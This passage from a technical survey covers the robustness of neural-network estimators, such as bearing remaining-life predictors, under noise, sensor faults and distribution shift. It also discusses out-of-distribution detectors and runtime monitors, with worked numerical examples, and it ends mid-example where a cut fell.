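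Suppose the training bearings had 60 hours left on average. If the output drifts to that average, an estimate of 120 hours falls by half, while an estimate of 62 hours barely changes. With ε at 10 hours, the second bearing would pass a stability test even at an extreme displacement, although the network had practically stopped using its input. A bearing with 5 hours left would appear to have 60, and overestimating remaining life is the dangerous kind of error. Rocha and colleagues consider this kind of failure more dangerous in some respects than a runaway prediction, because people are less likely to question a plausible average.

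Estimates don't always drift towards the constant. Kang and colleagues also tested a model that estimates people's ages from photographs. Blurring the photographs moved its estimates towards the constant, but impulse noise, which alters scattered pixels, moved them away from it, towards older ages. They tentatively suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. The direction of the deviation therefore depended on the kind of disturbance as well as its size.

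### Reconciling the two findings

Rocha and colleagues argue that each finding is correct in its own setting. They expect outputs to grow without bound in estimators that have few inputs, no output limit and no normalisation layers, which rescale the signal inside a network. High-dimensional inputs, normalisation and outputs confined to a fixed range make convergence to a constant more likely.

Layer normalisation shifts and scales the values in a layer so that their mean is zero and their standard deviation is one. Multiplying all the values by ten beforehand therefore doesn't change the result. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single such layer keeps the average output of an infinitely wide trained network bounded, however far the input lies from the data. Without one, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without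 limit.

They also trained ordinary, finite networks to predict a structural property of proteins, using only proteins with a small surface area. On larger proteins, networks with layer normalisation explained about 50% of the variation, compared with 31% for those without it. On proteins in the training size range, the figures were about 60% with layer normalisation and 58% without.

The theorem concerns an average over random starting weights, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular bearing network's outputs are bounded. Ziomek and colleagues show that some networks with layer normalisation can fit their training data perfectly and still produce unbounded outputs. They also note that a bounded prediction can still be wrong. For example, a bound of several hundred hours wouldn't help an engineer whose tolerance is 10 hours.

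Normalisation can't be the whole explanation either, because Kang and colleagues found similar weakening of the internal signal in networks with and without it. The researchers also moved away from the data in different ways. Xu and colleagues followed straight lines from the origin, along which inputs can become arbitrarily large. Blurring or rotating a photograph makes it unfamiliar but keeps its pixel values within their normal range. The same network's output could therefore drift towards an average on unfamiliar inputs of ordinary size and still change linearly on very large ones.

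The three bearing networks contain only convolutional, fully connected and ReLU layers, so their outputs must eventually change linearly as the input moves further in any fixed direction. It is an open question whether the outputs drift towards an average at disturbances of 5% to 40%, before they become linear.

### When stronger noise does less harm

Increasing the strength of a fixed random noise pattern moves the input away from the recorded reading along a straight line. If the output deviation never decreases along any such line, every pattern that exceeds the tolerance at one strength also exceeds it at all greater strengths, so the chance of a large deviation can't fall as the noise gets stronger. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, expect their bound on prediction error to rise with noise strength in a similar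 way, though they don't prove it and note that the error itself may fluctuate when the noise is weak.

A saturating function meets this condition but limits how far the output can move. For example, f(x) = 10 · tanh(x) levels off at 10 and −10. If the input starts at x = 0, the chance of an output deviation larger than ε = 5 rises from 27% at σ = 0.5 to 58% at σ = 1 and 78% at σ = 2. With ε = 12, the chance is zero at every σ, because the output can't move by more than 10. The formula based on the gradient at x = 0 would give 55% for ε = 12 at σ = 2, so it is badly wrong once the noise reaches the flat parts of the curve.

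A periodic function does not meet the condition. For example, an estimator that takes a shaft angle as input should give the same output after a full turn. For f(x) = 10 · sin(x), starting at x = 0, the deviation is 10 at a displacement of about 1.6 and returns to zero at about 3.1. With normal noise and a tolerance of ε = 5, the chance of a large deviation is 30% at σ = 0.5 and 59% at σ = 1, then levels off at 67%, the share of the cycle where the deviation exceeds the tolerance. With noise spread evenly between −w and w, the chance reaches 80% at w = 2.6 and falls to 67% at w = 3.1.

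A trained ReLU network would match such a function only within the range of its training data. Rocha and colleagues give the example of a sawtooth with fifty teeth. A ReLU network can represent it exactly, but a network trained on three teeth doesn't reproduce the other 47.

A narrow spike causes the clearest reversal. The three-neuron network has one, since its estimate is 100 hours everywhere except between x = −1 and x = 1. Suppose the recorded reading is x = −3 and ε is 5 hours. The deviation exceeds ε only if the noise moves the input to the right by between 2.5 and 3.5:

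| Noise σ | Chance of a deviation above 5 hours |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 6.6% |
| 3 | 8.1% |
| 10 | 3.8% |
| 30 | 1.3% |

Weak noise rarely moves the input as far as the spike, and very strong noise usually moves it past the spike or away from it. The input is most likely to land in the spike when σ is about equal to the distance to the spike's centre. In contrast, the largest output deviation for displacements up to δ rises from zero to 10 hours between δ = 2 and δ = 3 and never falls as δ grows further.

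With more inputs, the reversal can be far sharper. Noise is most likely to hit a tiny spike that is narrow in all d directions when σ equals the distance to the spike divided by √d, because the typical length of the noise then matches that distance. With 100 inputs and a spike at a distance of 3, the best σ is 0.3, and doubling it to 0.6 makes a hit more than ten trillion times less likely. If the spike is a long ridge, narrow in only one direction, noise hits it about as often as in the table. Random tests at a single high noise level could therefore find a ridge and still miss an isolated spike much closer to the recorded reading.

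## How fast does accuracy fall under noise and corruption of growing severity?

Engineers test how disturbances affect accuracy by adding increasingly strong noise to recorded inputs and comparing the estimates with the true values. The error often rises slowly at first because the estimator's error on clean inputs hides small deviations.

Suppose the estimate for a clean input is wrong by e, and noise moves it by a further D. The squared error becomes (e + D)² = e² + 2eD + D². If the noise moves the estimate up and down equally, the middle term averages to zero. Over a whole test set,

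error under noise = √(clean error² + s²)

where both errors are root-mean-square errors (RMSE) and s is the root-mean-square deviation. The table applies this to two invented bearing estimators, with all values in hours:

| Deviation caused by noise (s) | Error of estimator A | Error of estimator B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 14.1 | 10.2 |
| 20 | 22.4 | 20.1 |

B is more accurate than A in every row, but its error grows tenfold while A's slightly more than doubles. Many studies divide the error under noise by the clean error, which makes accurate estimators look fragile.

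### Noise on five data sets

Levene and Harris measured such curves for networks trained on five data sets. They added normal noise to each numeric input, with a standard deviation of σ times that input's standard deviation, and raised σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. At each step they drew the noise repeatedly, found the level that the mean squared error stayed below with 95% probability, and divided this bound by the clean mean squared error. The bound applies to the average over a data set, so individual predictions can be much worse.

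For the three networks that are classifiers, Levene and Harris replaced the squared error with the Brier score, which compares the predicted probabilities with the correct label and runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (all probability on a wrong label).

They fitted each curve with a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve that biologists use to describe growth:

f(σ) = d + (a − d) · exp(−exp(−b(σ − c)))

Here d is the lower limit, a is the plateau, b sets the steepness and c is the noise level at which the curve rises fastest. Levene and Harris expect a flat start while the network behaves almost linearly, then a steep rise, then a plateau once noise dominates the predictions. The fits explain more than 99% of the variation in every curve. With noise on all numeric inputs, the results were:

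| Data set | Records used | σ at which the bound doubles | Fitted plateau (multiple of clean error) | Overall robustness rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cancer deaths | 31 | 0.055 | 242 | 1 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 31 | 0.073 | 93 | 2 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,000 | 0.15 | 31 | 5 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 569 | 0.30 | 10 | 3 |
| Heart disease diagnosis | 237 | above 1 | 2.2 | 4 |

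The heart disease bound reached 1.94 times the clean error at σ = 1. For the digits, the doubling point rose from 0.15 to 0.46 when each pixel had only a 25% chance of being affected by noise.

The two regression sets are weak evidence about real estimators. Levene and Harris call them proofs of concept, and tested both networks on the data they were trained on because there were so few points. This probably makes the clean error too low, so the ratio doubles too soon. An average over 31 points also varies more between noise draws than an average over 1,000, which raises the 95% bound.

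The noise on these two sets has no physical counterpart either. The only input for cancer deaths is the calendar year, from 1990 to 2020. Those years have a standard deviation of about nine, so the noise that doubled the bound shifted the date by about half a year, and no sensor measures the calendar year with that kind of error.

Not every curve has all three parts. The cancer-deaths curve rises fastest at σ = 0.97 and at σ = 1 is only about 39% of the way to its plateau, so the plateau of 242 is an extrapolation. The breast cancer curve has no flat start when all the inputs are noisy.

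The heart disease result is also less reassuring than it looks. The network's clean Brier score was 0.106, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25, only 2.4 times as much, so the curve had little room to rise. At σ = 1 the bound was 0.205, so noise could have removed about two-thirds of the network's advantage over always predicting 50%. For the digits, doubling the score only raised it from 0.014 to 0.027, still far better than the heart disease network's score on clean data. The noise also left 19 of the 28 heart disease inputs unchanged because they are categorical.

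The overall ranking is the weakest part of the study. To compare the shapes of the error curves, Levene and Harris rescaled each one so that its lower limit is 0 and its plateau is 1. Cancer deaths rank as the most robust set because their curve is still far below its plateau at σ = 1, even though their error doubled first. The two regression sets are the top two in this ranking but the bottom two when ranked by the noise level at which error doubles. An engineer whose error tolerance is set in hours should use the unscaled errors.

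### Sensor faults in estimators of physical quantities

In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on virtual sensors, which estimate quantities that are hard to measure directly. They simulated ten kinds of sensor fault at 20 severities on nine data sets, disturbing one sensor at a time. At full severity, a constant offset equals three standard deviations of the sensor's normal readings, and a drift reaches that size by the end of the time window.

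The kind of fault mattered a good deal. Averaged over all severities, and typically across models and data sets, the error under each fault was this multiple of the clean error:

| Fault | Error ÷ clean error |
|---|---|
| Gradual clipping of high and low readings | 1.07 |
| Occasional outliers | 1.19 |
| Random noise | 1.55 |
| Steady drift | 1.55 |
| Constant offset | 1.81 |
| Sensor stuck at one value | 1.92 |

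An offset probably does more harm than random noise because its errors don't cancel over time.

Two of the models show why both the ratio and the error itself are needed. ModernTCN is a convolutional network, and XGBoost combines many decision trees. Each cell gives the clean RMSE followed by the average RMSE under faults:

| Estimated quantity | ModernTCN | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 2.4 → 5.3 | 9.5 → 12.4 |
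| Battery charge | 0.009 → 0.08 | 0.025 → 0.05 |
| Tyre temperature | 2.4 → 11.4 | 3.7 → 4.4 |

ModernTCN was more accurate than XGBoost on clean data in all three cases. Under faults, its heart-rate error grew by a larger factor than XGBoost's but remained less than half as large. On batteries and tyres, XGBoost was more accurate under faults, so choosing a model by clean accuracy would have worked only for heart rate.

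Brandt and colleagues also recorded the lowest severity at which any combination of fault and sensor made a model no better than always predicting the training average. For battery charge, XGBoost reached this point at a severity of 0.10 and ModernTCN only at 0.45, although XGBoost had the smallest average increase in error of all the models. A fault with a severity of 0.10 can still be serious. For a stuck sensor, severity measures where the reading is stuck rather than how far it has moved, so at low severity the sensor reports a constant value close to its average and the estimator has already lost the signal.

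Some published curves are almost flat. Bai and Harris (2026), in *StateFormer*, forecast the charge and health of simulated batteries over three years, with noise on the current and voltage readings:

| Noise level | Relative error |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.016% |
| 3% | 0.019% |
| 5% | 0.028% |
| 10% | 0.028% |

Ten times as much noise raised the error by only about 70%, which may be because random hourly errors largely cancel over three years. But the simulated batteries were also very alike. They followed the same schedule, and at 45 °C the standard deviation of their charge limits was less than 0.01 percentage points. A network that had learned the typical ageing curve and made little use of the sensor data could also have done well. A test on an unusually fast-ageing battery would help distinguish the two explanations.

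*A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025) describes tests on bearings with three kinds of noise, but at only one strength each, so the results can't show at what strength the error starts to rise. The estimates barely changed on one data set and became slightly worse in two of the three operating conditions on another. Ladner and colleagues describe only worst-case checks for the verification competition's bearing estimators, and these don't measure average error.

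A fault type absent from the training data can reduce accuracy far more than mild noise. In *Rethinking RUL Prediction*, Salinas-Camus, Goebel and Eleftheroglou (2025) trained a network on simulated turbofan engines with one type of fault, then tested it on engines that could also develop a second. Its RMSE rose from 33.7 to 82.9 cycles without any added sensor noise.

### Images at graded severity

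Testing at numbered severity levels became common with ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels each to a standard set of photographs.

The severity levels are not evenly spaced. For impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white, *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) lists the affected share of pixels as 3%, 6%, 9%, 17% and 27%. A curve plotted against level number can therefore steepen between levels 3 and 4 just because the noise nearly doubles. How much the disturbance grows also depends on the norm used to measure it. In the maximum-change norm, it is already about as large as it can be at level 1, since a single pixel may change from black to white. In the Euclidean norm, it roughly triples between levels 1 and 5.

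*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) describes a way to calibrate new corruptions against the ImageNet-C levels by measuring the similarity between clean and corrupted images before testing any model. The target similarity for level 1 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 6% of the brightness range, and the target for level 5 to 20–25%. Even the level 1 change is about twice 8/255, the limit that many worst-case studies use. The method's designers warn that different corruption types at the same level may not be equally difficult.

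Current models still lose accuracy at the higher levels. *SwordBench* (2026) tested CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, and found a visible drop from level 3 for Gaussian noise and from level 4 for shot noise, the grain that appears in low light. The largest drops came at level 5, which the benchmark then left out of its main experiments because the corruption often hid the object. Errors at that level may therefore occur because the image no longer shows enough to identify the object.

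ImageNet-C summarizes the curves in one score, the mean corruption error. For each corruption, it adds up a model's error rates over all levels and divides by the same sum for a reference model, originally the early image classifier AlexNet. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies the method to models that answer questions about images, using 49 corruptions, most at three levels. Qwen3-VL-30B had the best score on one set of questions, with 62.9% of the reference model's error. On a harder set, InternVL3.5-14B had the best score, 85.0%. These scores aren't comparable with the original ImageNet-C scores because the task and reference model differ.

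An accuracy curve can also hide changes that cancel out. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that stronger corruption did more damage to answers that had been correct but moved some wrong answers towards the correct one. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 images right, and corruption spoils 20 of those answers while correcting 5 others. Accuracy falls by 15 points, but 25 answers have changed. Similarly, if an estimator overestimates a bearing's remaining life, a faulty sensor that lowers the estimate can reduce the error.

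### Average error and the worst case

These curves all average over many disturbances, while a verifier looks for the worst one. The gap between the average and worst-case effects grows with the number of inputs because random errors partly cancel. For a nearly linear network with 784 inputs, such as the pixels of a handwritten digit, the worst disturbance of a given Euclidean length moves the output 28 times (√784) as far as a typical random one, so the squared deviation is 784 times as large.

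The gap between worst-case and random errors can be even larger when measured by the probability of exceeding a tolerance. Suppose a bearing estimator has 100 inputs, each with a slope of 10 hours per unit, and every reading may be off by up to δ = 0.1. If every error is at its maximum and pushes the estimate the same way, the estimate moves by 100 hours. If the errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −0.1 and 0.1, it typically moves by about 6 hours. With a tolerance of 30 hours, the stability property fails because the worst case exceeds the tolerance, but random errors would exceed it in fewer than one in a million estimates.

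The results for handwritten digits support the same conclusion. At the doubling point in the study by Levene and Harris, the noise on any pixel had a standard deviation of at most 0.08 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A misclassified digit has a Brier score of at least 0.25, so an average score of 0.027 means the network misclassified at most 11% of the digits. In the 2022 verification competition, tools apparently found worst-case changes of at most 0.05 per pixel that altered the label of 8 out of 15 digits on the smallest network. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough.

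Attacks on maintenance estimators can also be effective. In *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)* (2020), disturbances designed to mislead one remaining-life network raised the RMSE of a different network from 5.8 to 24.1, and a simpler one-step attack raised it to 12.2. By contrast, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2024) reports that attacks with a limit between 0.05 and 0.2 increased a hard-drive forecaster's error by only 1% to 5%, though a stronger attack might have increased it more.

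An airline that wants to know how much sensor noise will reduce accuracy across its fleet needs the average error under noise like that of its own sensors. If it also requires that no permitted reading move an estimate by more than 10 hours, it needs a worst-case check. Proving at every test reading that disturbances within δ move the estimate by at most ε would also limit the average error, since those disturbances could then raise the RMSE by at most ε.

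Some benchmarks use "worst" in a weaker sense. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg et al., 2026) reports each model's result under the most harmful of eight simulated faults. That result is an average over many readings and severities, so a model can do well on it even if every reading has a nearby input on which the model fails.

### Training for stability

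Engineers can make an estimator less sensitive by adding noise to its training data. A simple linear example shows both the benefit and the cost. Suppose the true remaining lives of bearings vary around their average with a standard deviation of 50 hours, and a sensor reading, converted to hours, gives the true value plus noise with a standard deviation of 25 hours. The estimator multiplies the reading's distance from the average by a weight w. Its mean squared error is

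(1 − w)² · 50² + w² · 25²

Training on clean readings gives w = 1, while training on noisy ones gives w = 50² ÷ (50² + 25²) = 0.8. On noisy readings, the second estimator has an RMSE of 22.4 hours, compared with 25 for the first. On clean readings, its RMSE is 10 hours, compared with zero for the first. It pulls every estimate towards the average, so a worn bearing with 50 hours less than average appears to have only 40 hours less, which is a dangerous overestimate.

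Brandt and colleagues measured the trade-off on a transformer network with three methods. Adversarial training adds disturbances from a worst-case search to the training data. Sensor dropout blanks out random sensors during training. The third method, fault pretraining, first teaches the network to reconstruct readings that simulated faults have damaged. The table sets the ordinary network's errors to 100 and gives the geometric mean over the nine data sets:

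| Training | Clean error | Error under faults | Error under faults ÷ clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 100 | 1.72 |
| Adversarial | 133 | 97 | 1.25 |
| Sensor dropout | 127 | 110 | 1.48 |
| Fault pretraining | 120 | 89 | 1.27 |

All three methods lowered the ratio of error under faults to clean error, but mostly by making the clean error larger. Adversarial training raised the clean error by a third and lowered the error under faults by only 3%. For heart rate, it raised the clean RMSE from 6.9 to 13.1 beats per minute and the RMSE under faults from 12.5 to 15.4, yet the ratio fell from 1.8 to 1.2. It did help with tyre temperature, where the error under faults fell from 8.2 to 4.6 and the clean error fell slightly.

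Sensor dropout works well if a separate detector identifies the fault, despite its poor results in the table. When the researchers replaced the faulty sensor's readings with their average, the network trained with dropout had an error only 3% above its clean error, compared with 72% for the ordinary network. This assumes the fault detector is reliable. Each model was also trained only once, so small differences between methods may not reappear if the models are retrained.

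The benefit also depends on the type of fault. Windmann and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the relative loss of accuracy on air-quality and wind-turbine data, where noise did the most harm. On road-traffic data, where missing and frozen readings mattered more, it increased the relative loss but lowered the absolute error. These effects held across three training runs. Another method, which rescales each input window, lowered the squared error on clean traffic data by 0.063 on average but raised the error under the worst fault by 0.071.

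In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to find the centre of a toy road in camera images 112 pixels wide. Adding a penalty for breaking the local stability property made the network satisfy the property far more often in tests, but it didn't improve the proofs. For one image and a δ of 0.001, the verifier could only show that the horizontal position lay between pixels 9 and 107 for the ordinary network, and between 8 and 107 for the one trained with the penalty. At 0.01, the bounds covered the whole image for both. The verifier's bounds may have been too loose to reflect the improvement. Training aimed at provable stability can tighten the bounds, but it can reduce accuracy much more, as it did for Kaulen's image classifiers.

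## When does a perturbed input become out-of-distribution, and can that be detected?

The size of a perturbation does not by itself determine whether an input becomes out-of-distribution. A small perturbation can produce a combination of readings that never occurs in the training data, while a large one can turn one ordinary reading into another. Test accuracy is evidence only about inputs that resemble the test data, so engineers need another way to recognise inputs that don't.

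### Distance and familiarity

Suppose two sensors measure a bearing's vibration and temperature. Both readings rise under heavy load, so their correlation in the training data is 0.9. Engineers rescale each reading to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The covariance matrix, which records how much each reading varies and how much the two vary together, then has the rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1).

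The Mahalanobis distance d uses this matrix, Σ, to measure how unusual a reading is. For a displacement v = (v₁, v₂) from the mean,

d² = vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v = (v₁² − 1.8 · v₁v₂ + v₂²) ÷ 0.19

If both readings rise by 1, d² is 0.2 ÷ 0.19, or about 1.05. If vibration rises by 1 while temperature falls by 1, d² is 3.8 ÷ 0.19 = 20. The last column below assumes that the readings are normally distributed.

| Displacement | Euclidean length | Mahalanobis distance | Ordinary readings at least this unusual |
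|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.03 | 59% |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | 4.47 | 0.005% |

The stability property treats both displacements alike, since they have the same size in either norm.

An even shorter displacement, (0.7, −0.7), has a length of about 1, but fewer than 1% of ordinary readings are as unusual. A bearing that goes from light to heavy load might move from (−1.5, −1.5) to (1.5, 1.5), a displacement of length 4.2, yet about 31% of ordinary readings are more unusual than either endpoint.

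The Mahalanobis distance works best when the data form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a test suite for detectors, lists this assumption as a weakness. If the training bearings ran only at 2,000 and 6,000 revolutions per minute, equally often, their mean speed is 4,000. A bearing running at that speed gets a distance of zero, although the training data include no bearings at that speed.

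No natural threshold separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) compares the problem to the puzzle of how many grains of sand make a heap. In practice, engineers set a threshold by choosing a false-alarm rate. In the two-sensor example, a threshold of 3.03 flags 1% of ordinary readings. It flags a displacement of 0.96 from the mean if the two readings move in opposite directions, but if they rise together, the displacement must reach 4.2.

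The share of normal inputs that a detector is set to flag can be high. *Assesing the Viability of Unsupervised Learning with Autoencoders for Predictive Maintenance* (2026) describes a threshold for helicopter engines that flags about 15% of the healthy training readings. It also notes that readings change in normal operation between idling, cruising and taking off, so a deployed detector might need a separate threshold for each.

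### Unfamiliar inputs and the ODD

The ODD is a specification that engineers write, while familiarity depends on the data they collected. The bearing ODD used as an example earlier allows temperatures from −40 to 120 °C and speeds up to 6,000 revolutions per minute, or up to 4,000 above 100 °C. All four combinations are possible:

| | Like the training data | Unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
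| **Inside the ODD** | 60 °C at 3,000 rpm, a common cruise condition | A start at −35 °C, when every training bearing ran in a mild climate |
| **Outside the ODD** | 110 °C at 5,000 rpm, which exceeds the speed limit but appears in test-rig recordings | 150 °C after the bearing has lost its oil |

Familiar inputs outside the ODD are a problem in practice. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Only 64% of the 12,212 images in the standard training set met their ODD's limits on the aircraft's position and attitude, so they removed the rest before training.

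Neither boundary marks where the network is accurate. Dario and colleagues call the set of inputs on which a model is correct its "model scope". Their network made errors on 20% of ordinary test images. A network can also do well on unfamiliar inputs. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) trained an ensemble of networks to predict airflow over fastback cars. Its average error in drag was 5.7% on new fastbacks, 4.3% on notchbacks and 9.9% on estate cars. The training data included no notchbacks or estate cars.

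### Why class probabilities don't carry over

Researchers developed most OOD detectors for image classifiers. A classifier outputs a probability for each label, so the simplest detector flags an input when its highest probability is low. An estimator outputs only a number, and an estimate of 80 hours looks the same whether the network was trained on thousands of similar bearings or none. *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) tested a detector that used only a regression network's output, and the detector had to give every input the same score.

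Engineers can add a second output that predicts the spread of the error. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends the standard deviation of the predicted distribution as the score for regression. But training fits this output to the scatter in the training data. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) point out in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* that nothing trains it outside the range of that data.

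A classifier's class probabilities aren't a dependable way to detect out-of-distribution inputs either. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that these probabilities measure uncertainty about which known label fits, not whether any of them does. A network trained only to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck.

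### Scores for estimators

Researchers usually evaluate a score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

A feature-distance score applies the two-sensor calculation inside the network. Engineers run the training inputs through the network, record the values in its last hidden layer (the features), and compute their mean and covariance. The score for a new input is the Mahalanobis distance of its features from that mean. A common alternative is the distance from its features to those of the nearest training examples.

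Feature-based detection fails if the network gives familiar and unfamiliar inputs the same features. In the three-neuron network used to explain verifiers, all three neurons output zero for every x at or below −1, so the features at x = −300 are identical to those at x = −1. Li and colleagues found that a classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs much the same features as cats, and the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of only 0.537.

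Ensemble disagreement is the standard deviation of the estimates from several networks, often five, trained on the same data from different random seeds. It is 1.6 hours if the networks estimate 118, 119, 120, 121 and 122 hours, and 49 hours if they estimate 60, 75, 95, 140 and 180. The method doesn't compare the input with the training data directly, so it detects an unfamiliar input only if the networks extrapolate differently. If all five estimates moved toward the training average of 60 hours on such an input, the score would be close to zero.

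Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a second network that compresses each input into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder learns to rebuild the training data well, so a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar input. In the two-sensor example, a simple autoencoder could store only the average of the two readings and use it to rebuild both. It would rebuild (1, 1) perfectly but turn (1, −1) into (0, 0), an error of 1.41. It would also rebuild (10, 10) perfectly, although that input is far outside the training data. OOD-RL-Bench also notes this weakness in autoencoders, which can reconstruct some OOD inputs too well.

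Curvature-based scores measure how much the estimate could change if the weights moved in ways that barely affect the fit to the training data. Sharma and colleagues' version is called SCOD, and it works in three steps:

1. For every training input, compute the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, which gives the effect of each weight on the estimate.
2. Find the few directions u₁, …, u_k in weight space that most affect the training estimates. Storing the full matrix of weight interactions would take too much memory, so SCOD uses a random compression called a sketch.
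3. For a new input, compute the gradient g and remove the part that lies along those directions.

The score is roughly proportional to the squared length of what remains:

score ≈ ‖g‖² − (u₁ · g)² − … − (u_k · g)²

The full formula also takes into account how strongly the data constrain each direction.

For example, an estimator f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ might be trained on readings in which x₁ always equals x₂. Its gradient with respect to the weights is (x₁, x₂), so every training gradient points along (1, 1), and the data determine only the sum of the weights. Weights of (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) fit equally well and both give 1 at (1, 1), but at (1, −1) they give 0 and 1 respectively. The score is 0 at (1, 1) and 2 at (1, −1). It is also 0 at (10, 10), although the data determine the estimate there only if the relationship is still linear that far out.

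Sharma and colleagues tested SCOD on a network trained on data about red wines and then given data about white ones. They also tested it on a network trained on images that a wing-mounted camera took on clear mornings, then given images from other times of day and other weather. Across their regression and classification tests, SCOD often matched or beat an ensemble of five networks, although it needs only one trained network. Cofer lists SCOD as an input monitor among the tools for trustworthy machine learning at Collins Aerospace.

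### Measured limits

Detectors that work well on images may not work well on learned estimators. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 detectors on networks that predict properties of crystals, such as stiffness. In each of 264 settings, they held out one group of materials, such as carbides, and trained on the rest. They checked whether the detectors could use the networks' features to tell the held-out group from the rest. The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.531, barely better than guessing.

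To find out why, Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell familiar features from held-out ones, using labels that a real detector wouldn't have. For two of the five properties, its average AUROC was about 0.60, so the features contained some information that the detectors missed. For the other three, it was about 0.50, which suggests that the networks had discarded the relevant information. A network can predict bulk stiffness from broad quantities such as density, so training does little to preserve the details that distinguish a carbide. Training a network to classify, by contrast, tends to organise its features around the classes.

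The low average exaggerates the danger because many of the shifts did no harm. The networks' error was larger on the held-out group than on in-distribution data in only 153 of the 264 settings. In those settings, the best detector's AUROC rose by about 0.18 each time the ratio of held-out to in-distribution error doubled, although this trend explained less than half of the variation. Detection therefore tended to be better when error rose more, but a moderate rise could still go unnoticed.

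The study didn't include ensembles or SCOD. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) reports a test of ensembles on six regression data sets, including concrete strength and power-plant output, with normal noise of variance 5 added to the inputs. The ensemble's confidence responded only partly to the noise. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network repeatedly with random neurons switched off, was largely insensitive to it. The method proposed in the paper responded clearly, but its developers had an interest in that result.

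### Moderate shifts can escape detection

Dario and colleagues measured detection at three levels of severity. Their OOD monitor computes four properties of each image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and rejects the image if any property is outside its usual range. They applied five kinds of corruption to 2,212 runway images. The table gives percentages of all images for two of them:

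| Corruption | Network wrong | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | Correct but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Frosted blur, level 1 | 27.2 | 5.2 | 22.0 | 14.4 |
| Frosted blur, level 2 | 38.6 | 6.0 | 32.7 | 13.4 |
| Frosted blur, level 3 | 40.7 | 28.4 | 12.4 | 43.3 |
| Defocus blur, level 1 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 17.3 | 26.7 |
| Defocus blur, level 2 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 0.0 | 57.9 |

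Level 2 of frosted blur is the most worrying case. The network's error rate had almost doubled, but the monitor rejected 19% of the images, the same share as without blur. The network was wrong on 41% of the images the monitor accepted. The monitor rejected many more images only at level 3, where the error rate was barely higher than at level 2.

With defocus blur, the monitor caught every error at level 2 by rejecting every image. With random noise, it rejected almost all the images even at the lowest level, although the network would have been right on 68% of them. The severity that triggers an alarm therefore depends on which properties the monitor measures, and it may be well below or well above the severity at which the network starts to fail.

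Some shifts can't be seen in the inputs. Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods that give each estimate a range meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. They used seven engineering data sets and three levels of shift. Without a shift, the conformal methods, which use held-out examples to set the range's width, covered at least 94.6% of the true values on every data set. Under the hardest shift, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give a range.

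The twelfth method gives no range when too few held-out examples resemble the new input. On the five data sets where the hardest shift lay beyond the training range, it sensibly gave no range 98% of the time. On the other two, the inputs still resembled the held-out examples. One covered turbofan engines with a fault mode missing from the training data, the kind of change that more than doubled the error in tests by Salinas-Camus and colleagues. The other came from an air-quality sensor entering its first winter. At most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range on any single input, but cold weather and ageing had changed the relationship between the readings and the true pollution level, which can't be detected from the inputs alone.

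Wider ranges don't necessarily help. Lawal and colleagues found that a Gaussian process could reach full coverage with ranges twice as wide as the entire spread of true values, which is too wide to be useful to a maintenance planner.

### Beyond the proved regions

A proof of local stability applies to familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike, but only within δ of the recorded reading.

Suppose engineers prove that a network f is stable within δ = 2 of a reading at x = 1. They then build a second network:

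h(x) = f(x) + 1,000 · ReLU(x − 3)

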